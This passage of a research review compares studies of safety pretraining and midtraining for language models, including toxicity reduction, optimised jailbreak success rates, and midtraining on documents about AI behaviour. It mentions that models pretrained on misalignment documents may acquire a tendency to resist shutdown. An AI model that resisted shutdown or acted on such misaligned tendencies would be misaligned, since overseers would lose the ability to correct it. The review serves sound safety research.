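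Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The idea comes from work by Li and colleagues on toxic pretraining data. A model that has seen many examples of a behaviour may represent it more distinctly, so training can suppress it without disturbing much else. This would explain why timing matters, if that representation takes a long time to form. But the post-training data contained few examples of the behaviour, and it isn't obvious how training a model to refuse toxic requests would pick out and suppress a tendency to resist shutdown.

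Another possible explanation is that the recipe suited some of the base models better than others. This is least plausible for the comparison between the control and the model trained on misalignment documents throughout. They shared 99% of their data and had the same training schedule, so their best learning rates are probably close. It is more plausible for the models trained on the documents late, because recent training may take more updates to override, and a recipe with a fixed number of steps could stop too early.

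Familiarity with the test is another, simpler possible explanation. The misalignment documents described the same situations as the questions and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. A model trained on millions of them may understand the questions better than the control does. Before post-training, it would use that understanding to predict how a badly behaved AI would answer. Once post-training has trained it to be a helpful assistant, the same understanding could help it recognise the aligned answer. The control would stay closer to guessing.

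The most useful experiment would post-train three base models (the control, the model with early misalignment documents, and the model with late ones) at three SFT learning rates, with two seeds each. If Tice and colleagues' explanation is right, the early-document model should stay below the control at every rate that produces a usable assistant. If the results instead depend on how well the recipe suits each base model, the models' ranking should change with the learning rate, and the late-document model should improve when SFT is stronger. The 18 runs would take about 12% of the compute used for one of the original arms.

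Two easier checks could come first. Testing checkpoints saved during SFT and DPO would show whether the late-document model was still improving when training stopped. Comparing the early-document model with the control on the questions that had no matching documents would test the familiarity explanation. If that explanation is right, the early-document model's advantage should be much smaller on those questions. To test the first explanation more directly, a researcher could remove the safety examples from post-training. If those examples are what suppresses the behaviour, the early-document model should lose its advantage.

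None of these runs could rule out an unlucky control. Checking for that would take repeats of at least the 50-billion-token midtraining stage.

### The three studies side by side

| | Maini and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Ordinary, filtered, rewritten and tagged data | Interventions from 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never | Unfiltered, filtered, misalignment documents, alignment documents |
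| Shared recipe | Instruction tuning, then GSM8K | The same two stages, each one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | SFT for two epochs, then DPO |
| Exceptions | Tagged examples for tag-trained arms | None described | None |
| Source of settings | Not given in the preprint | Not given; no search described | Olmo 3's recipe |
| What the error bars cover | None shown for attack success | Five sets of sampled replies | Eight question formats |
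| Main result | 38.8% against 23.0% after GSM8K, or 8.3% with SafeBeam | Best start time depends on the decoding method | 34% against 9% after post-training |
| Best-supported claim | Safety data lowers attack success after this maths fine-tuning | Start time and amount together affect safety | The benefit of alignment documents survives this SFT and DPO |
| Main open question | Size of the gap after gentler fine-tuning | Whether timing matters when the amount is equal | Whether the benefit survives RL or better-matched safety data |

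## Published studies that varied post-training across the same base models

Researchers learn more about a pretraining intervention when they put the same base models through several kinds or strengths of post-training. In one study, the ranking of the base models reversed under every method tried. In another, the ranking mostly held, but the gap between a midtrained model and its control ranged from zero to 53 percentage points. Both studies varied the method, its strength or the data, but neither describes a search for settings that suited each base model.

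### Toxic pretraining data and four ways to reduce toxicity

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on C4, a filtered web dataset, mixed with posts from the forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points while keeping the amount of clean text at about 20 billion tokens. They pretrained two models with different seeds at each share.

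They then tried to make the models less toxic in four ways:

- a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output;
- steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a "toxic" direction while it writes;
- SFT on general instruction data;
- DPO on a general preference dataset.

The study steered 30 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and varied the steering strength by design, using values of 4, 8 and 12. Prompting and steering don't change the model's weights, so they count as post-training only in a loose sense. The study also used SFT and DPO to check whether the finding extended to other methods, apparently with one set of settings per method for all the base models.

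The table compares the model pretrained on clean text with the one pretrained on 10% toxic text. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

| Method | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% toxic | RTP: clean | RTP: 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
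| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on data that included toxic text was more toxic than the other model, by 8 points on Toxigen and 15 on RTP. After each treatment it was less toxic on both tests, so someone who compared only the base models would have picked the one that was more toxic after treatment.

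The reversal was much larger after DPO than after SFT, though. After DPO, the model with toxic pretraining led by 11 and 17 points. After SFT, it led by about 2 points on each test, which could be noise with two pretraining seeds. The SFT result is good evidence that the initial disadvantage disappeared, but only weak evidence that it turned into an advantage.

Adding more toxic text reduced toxicity only up to a point. After DPO, the Toxigen score fell from 38.9 with no toxic text to 33.9 at a 5% share, 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10%. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main comparison because of those steering results, and choosing a model this way would normally exaggerate its advantage. But the DPO scores were lowest at nearly the same share, so luck in the choice probably accounts for little of the effect.

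### How the more toxic base model can end up less toxic

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in. Several features then share a direction in the network's activations, and suppressing one disturbs the others. Li and colleagues measure this sharing for a feature i as

max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a unit vector pointing in a feature's direction. A value near 0 means that the feature has a direction largely to itself.

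They trained tiny transformers to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, and made some of the features rare. As the rare features appeared more often in the training data, they shared directions with other features less. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on very little toxic text would represent toxicity mixed up with unrelated ideas. Adding more toxic text would help the model represent toxicity separately, so later training or steering could suppress it more cleanly.

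Tests on the larger models give this some support. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of each attention head separated toxic from harmless text slightly better in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, by about 1 percentage point on average. The toxic-data model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which may matter more because steering acts on only the best 30 heads.

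The prompting result also fits this explanation. On RTP, the prompt barely changed the clean model's score (31.2 to 31.0), but it lowered the other model's from 46.1 to 24.8. A model can follow an instruction to avoid toxic language only if it can recognize toxic language. The other model also had more toxicity to remove, which could explain why the gap between the scores narrowed, but wouldn't by itself explain why its score fell below the clean model's.

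Tice and colleagues borrowed this explanation for the similar reversal in their study, although they used no steering and their models' tendency to misbehave is a much more complex property than toxic wording.

### The same steering strength is not the same dose

Steering also does some damage, which Li and colleagues measured as the rise in prediction error on ordinary web text. Medium steering raised the error by 0.12 in the clean model and by 0.23 in the model with 10% toxic data. Strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. Comparing the two models at equal strength is therefore a fixed-recipe comparison with unequal side effects, since the same strength did about twice as much damage to the second model.

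Comparing the two models at equal prediction error is fairer. The clean model had an error of 2.88 with strong steering, and the other model had an error of 2.85 with medium steering.

| Model | Prediction error | Toxigen | RTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, strong steering | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

The model with toxic pretraining keeps a large lead on Toxigen but loses its lead on RTP. At weak steering, where the two models' errors are already close (2.63 and 2.65), it leads on both tests. So the reversal on RTP holds for light steering but may not hold for heavier steering when the models are compared at similar error. DPO avoids this problem because the models' errors after it were close (2.71 and 2.73). The DPO result is therefore the strongest evidence for the reversal, although a search over learning rates and β for each model could still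 change its size.

The experiment measured toxic wording, but a model can be bad at refusing harmful requests without being rude. A small test with optimised jailbreaks, the kind of attack Sam and colleagues also used, came closer to measuring refusal. The attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 82% with the other. Strong steering lowered those figures to 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, counting only uncertainty from the choice of requests, and the second model's prediction error is worst under strong steering.

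### Midtraining on a motive, then fine-tuning on ambiguous examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made the post-training data the main factor. They asked whether midtraining on documents about how an AI should behave can determine what a model learns from examples that fit more than one motive.

Baines and colleagues' main task is an invented one in which the model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's motive could be profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew, or following a charter, a list of rules that favour, for example, qualified crews with fewer voyages that year. They midtrained one copy of each base model on documents about charter-following clerks, another on documents about profit-maximising clerks, and a control on ordinary text. They then gave all the copies the same instruction tuning, before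 fine-tuning them on 8,192 examples of the task.

In the ambiguous version of those examples, the charter and the profit motive always pick the same crew. In other versions, the motives disagree in 2% of the examples, and the answer favours one of them. In another version, the motives disagree in every example and the answer follows the charter. The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion weights), followed the charter in test cases where the motives disagreed. For each of the two motive-midtrained copies, midtraining used 190 million tokens of documents.

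| Task fine-tuning | Charter midtraining | Control | Profit midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous only | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

Baines and colleagues emphasise the third row, in which 164 examples were enough to make the charter-midtrained model choose profit most of the time. Even so, the ranking of the base models doesn't change. In every row, the charter-midtrained model follows the charter more often than any other model or ties for first, though its lead over the control falls from 53 points in the top row to 15, 8 and then 0 in the rows below.

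Part of that shrinkage is unavoidable when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. Odds are less affected by this. The charter-midtrained model's odds of following the charter were about 15 times the control's with ambiguous examples, and about 3 times with 2% of examples favouring profit. So the effect of midtraining weakened but didn't quite vanish in this model.

It more or less did in the smaller models. The next table gives the rate for charter midtraining and the control at the largest midtraining budget both received.

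| Model | Ambiguous only | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 65% against 22% | 9% against 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 75% against 43% | 5% against 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion weights | 90% against 37% | 13% against 5% |

The ranking changed here only for the 27-billion-parameter model, by 5 points. Each cell has only one training run, so this may well be chance. The four controls of that size, which differed mainly in how much ordinary text they saw, followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning. That range roughly shows how much results can vary without any intervention.

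The 164 examples are only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they are the only direct evidence in it of what to do when the motives disagree, and they all show the same behavior. This makes their effect less surprising. The result matters in practice because a developer's real post-training data might contain a similar handful of cases by accident.

Baines and colleagues also gave two of the charter-midtrained models a set of chat questions. One model had been fine-tuned only on ambiguous data, while the other's data included the 2% that favoured profit. Their answers showed equal knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making money about equally often. Researchers who relied on chat questions would have concluded that the change in fine-tuning data made no difference.

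### How the fine-tuning settings were chosen

Baines and colleagues don't describe any search over fine-tuning settings. For all three kinds of midtraining, they used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and two passes through the data. They adjusted the task by setting the crews' prices so that the control would choose roughly evenly between the motives. This lets the test detect a shift toward either motive, but it doesn't match the fine-tuning settings to each model.

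The result therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning data, but this design can't show whether it also depends on the learning rate. A tenfold lower rate might let the charter-midtrained model keep more of its motive, or might only slow the same change. Comparisons between model sizes are also harder to interpret, because the LoRA weights for GLM-4.5-Air covered different parts of the network from those for Gemma.

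A second invented task does vary the strength of fine-tuning. The models were midtrained on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with odd rules. The fine-tuning data then demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. The table shows how often the midtrained models used the four omitted rules when a problem called for them.

| Model | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
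|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion weights | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Controls not trained on text about Python 4 used these rules about 1% of the time or less, so the ranking never changed. But the size of the midtrained models' lead depended on when fine-tuning stopped. The 31-billion-parameter model kept almost all of its lead after 256 examples but had lost more than half of it after 1,024.

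The table alone doesn't show that larger models retain midtraining better, because they were also trained on more documents, in proportion to their size. When all three models were trained on the same 40 million tokens, GLM-4.5-Air fell from 41% to 10%, much like the 12-billion-parameter model.

### Where midtraining stopped helping

In the trading task, the benefit of midtraining grew with the number of tokens at first. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model with 12 billion weights followed the charter 18% of the time with 1 million tokens of documents, 39% with 5 million, 49% with 19 million and 65% with 50 million. Its controls stayed between 18% and 29%. A model with 4 billion weights showed no clear effect at any number of tokens.

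GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after 190 million tokens of midtraining and 89% after 1 billion, though that test left little room for improvement. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the same increase in midtraining only raised the rate from 13% to 17%. Changing a few dozen examples in every thousand would have had a much larger effect than this fivefold increase.

Midtraining also did less for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing crews appeared in the midtraining documents but never decided an answer in fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, the control and the charter-midtrained model both learned the other five rules almost perfectly. On the two rules that fine-tuning left out, midtraining raised the success rate from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter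 Gemma model. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Some of what looks like generalisation from principles may therefore come from midtraining examples that resemble the fine-tuning task.

With identical post-training, a test on the five demonstrated rules would show no benefit from midtraining, but a test on the other two would show a 34-point benefit in the largest model.

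### Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Baines and colleagues then replaced the supervised training with RL on the same ambiguous cases. They needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting change in weights to Google's post-trained version.

After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, this charter-midtrained model followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control (the paper's text gives the lead as 34 points). After RL without written reasoning, the lead was 8 points, and all the models chose profit slightly more than half the time. With written reasoning, the lead was moderate before RL and shrank slightly during it. The midtrained model's reasoning often covered the charter's rules, sometimes repeating phrases from the midtraining documents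 word for word, but the model still chose the cheapest crew.

The ranking held here too, but the choice of algorithm changed the size of the effect. RL rewards only the final choice, so in ambiguous cases a model can earn full reward by acting on whichever motive is already easier for it. The comparison is weakened by a difference in training data, since the charter-midtrained model had seen 190 million tokens of documents and its control only 50 million tokens of ordinary text. The RL runs also differed in length (768 updates without reasoning, 256 with it), and each result comes from one run.

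Other 2026 studies had conflicting results on whether the effects of midtraining survive RL. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to Baines and colleagues, this improved the models' behaviour in tests where they acted as agents, and the improvement could last through later RL. Baines and colleagues also report that Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when post-training taught the model to reason. The two companies used different models, documents and post-training, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

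### A test of the interaction in earlier midtraining work

The experiments with ambiguous examples build on *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues (not the group that studied toxic data). They midtrained models on documents explaining the principles behind a model's intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behaviour. Their controls included a model that was only fine-tuned on those examples and an instruction-tuned model given neither step. For one 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5, they reported misalignment rates of 68% with neither step, 48% with fine-tuning alone and 5% with both midtraining and fine-tuning.

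Those controls show what midtraining adds to this fine-tuning. They don't show whether midtraining changes what the model learns from fine-tuning or simply has an effect of its own, which would appear without any fine-tuning on the behaviour. To separate the two, Baines and colleagues repeated a simpler experiment from the same work with all four combinations. Some of the midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability and others linked it to America. The fine-tuning examples merely showed the liking. If T is how strongly the model favours affordability (or America), M is midtraining and F is the cream-cheese fine-tuning, the interaction is

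[T(M, F) − T(no M, F)] − [T(M, no F) − T(no M, no F)]

A positive value means that midtraining has more effect on models that also get the fine-tuning. Across six models and two topics, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, midtraining about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese examples than with them. The confidence intervals come from a single training run per condition, so they omit variation between runs and are probably too narrow.

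Baines and colleagues also retrained the Qwen2.5 model with some of the fine-tuning examples reversed to show the opposite of the intended behaviour. With no reversed examples, the misalignment rate was 44% after fine-tuning alone and 6% with midtraining as well. With 2% reversed, the rates were 65% and 31%, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 38 points to 34. The midtrained model had the lower rate at every share they tested, but with 20% reversed its rate reached 67%, the same as the instruction-tuned baseline's.

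The benefit of midtraining persisted much better with 2% contrary data in this experiment than in the trading task, probably because the other 98% of examples still demonstrated the intended behaviour. In the trading task, those examples were neutral. A claim about whether midtraining is robust to "2% conflicting data" is incomplete unless it also describes the rest of the data.

### Tuning the settings for each arm

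These studies vary the post-training data, which is different from tuning the post-training settings. No safety-pretraining study found by October 2026 had tuned those settings separately for each base model.

The nearest precedent, which concerns pretraining settings, is *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives that used automatic scores for faults such as toxic language, and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of objective and task. The most successful alternative put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each piece of text and asked for "good" text at test time, similar to the harmfulness tag that Maini and colleagues later used. The models were small, with about 124 million weights, and the study did not turn them into chat assistants. Later work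 has used much larger models and turned them into chat assistants, but it hasn't kept the separate tuning.

A project proposed in 2026 on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, would improve the estimates of noise by using two pretraining seeds, and four seeds for each intervention and for post-training. Over two stages, the project would pretrain models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, and apply methods such as SFT, DPO and RL at five points between 20% and 100% of the way through pretraining. It has not reported any results yet, and the team hopes to submit the work to a conference in 2027.

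The proposal gives every base model in a stage identical post-training. As one exception, the team plans to repeat post-training for a baseline and the best intervention, with general data in place of the safety data. This would help show whether safety-oriented pretraining can replace safety post-training or only add to it. The team would also further fine-tune a few final models in three ways meant to weaken their safety, one of which uses the school maths problems that Maini and colleagues used.

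The plan doesn't vary the learning rate, though doing so would take very little extra compute. Each post-training run in the larger stage takes about 55 GPU-hours. Adding a lower and a higher rate for the baseline and the best intervention, with two pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds, would take 16 more runs and about 880 GPU-hours, compared with 247,500 for the whole project.
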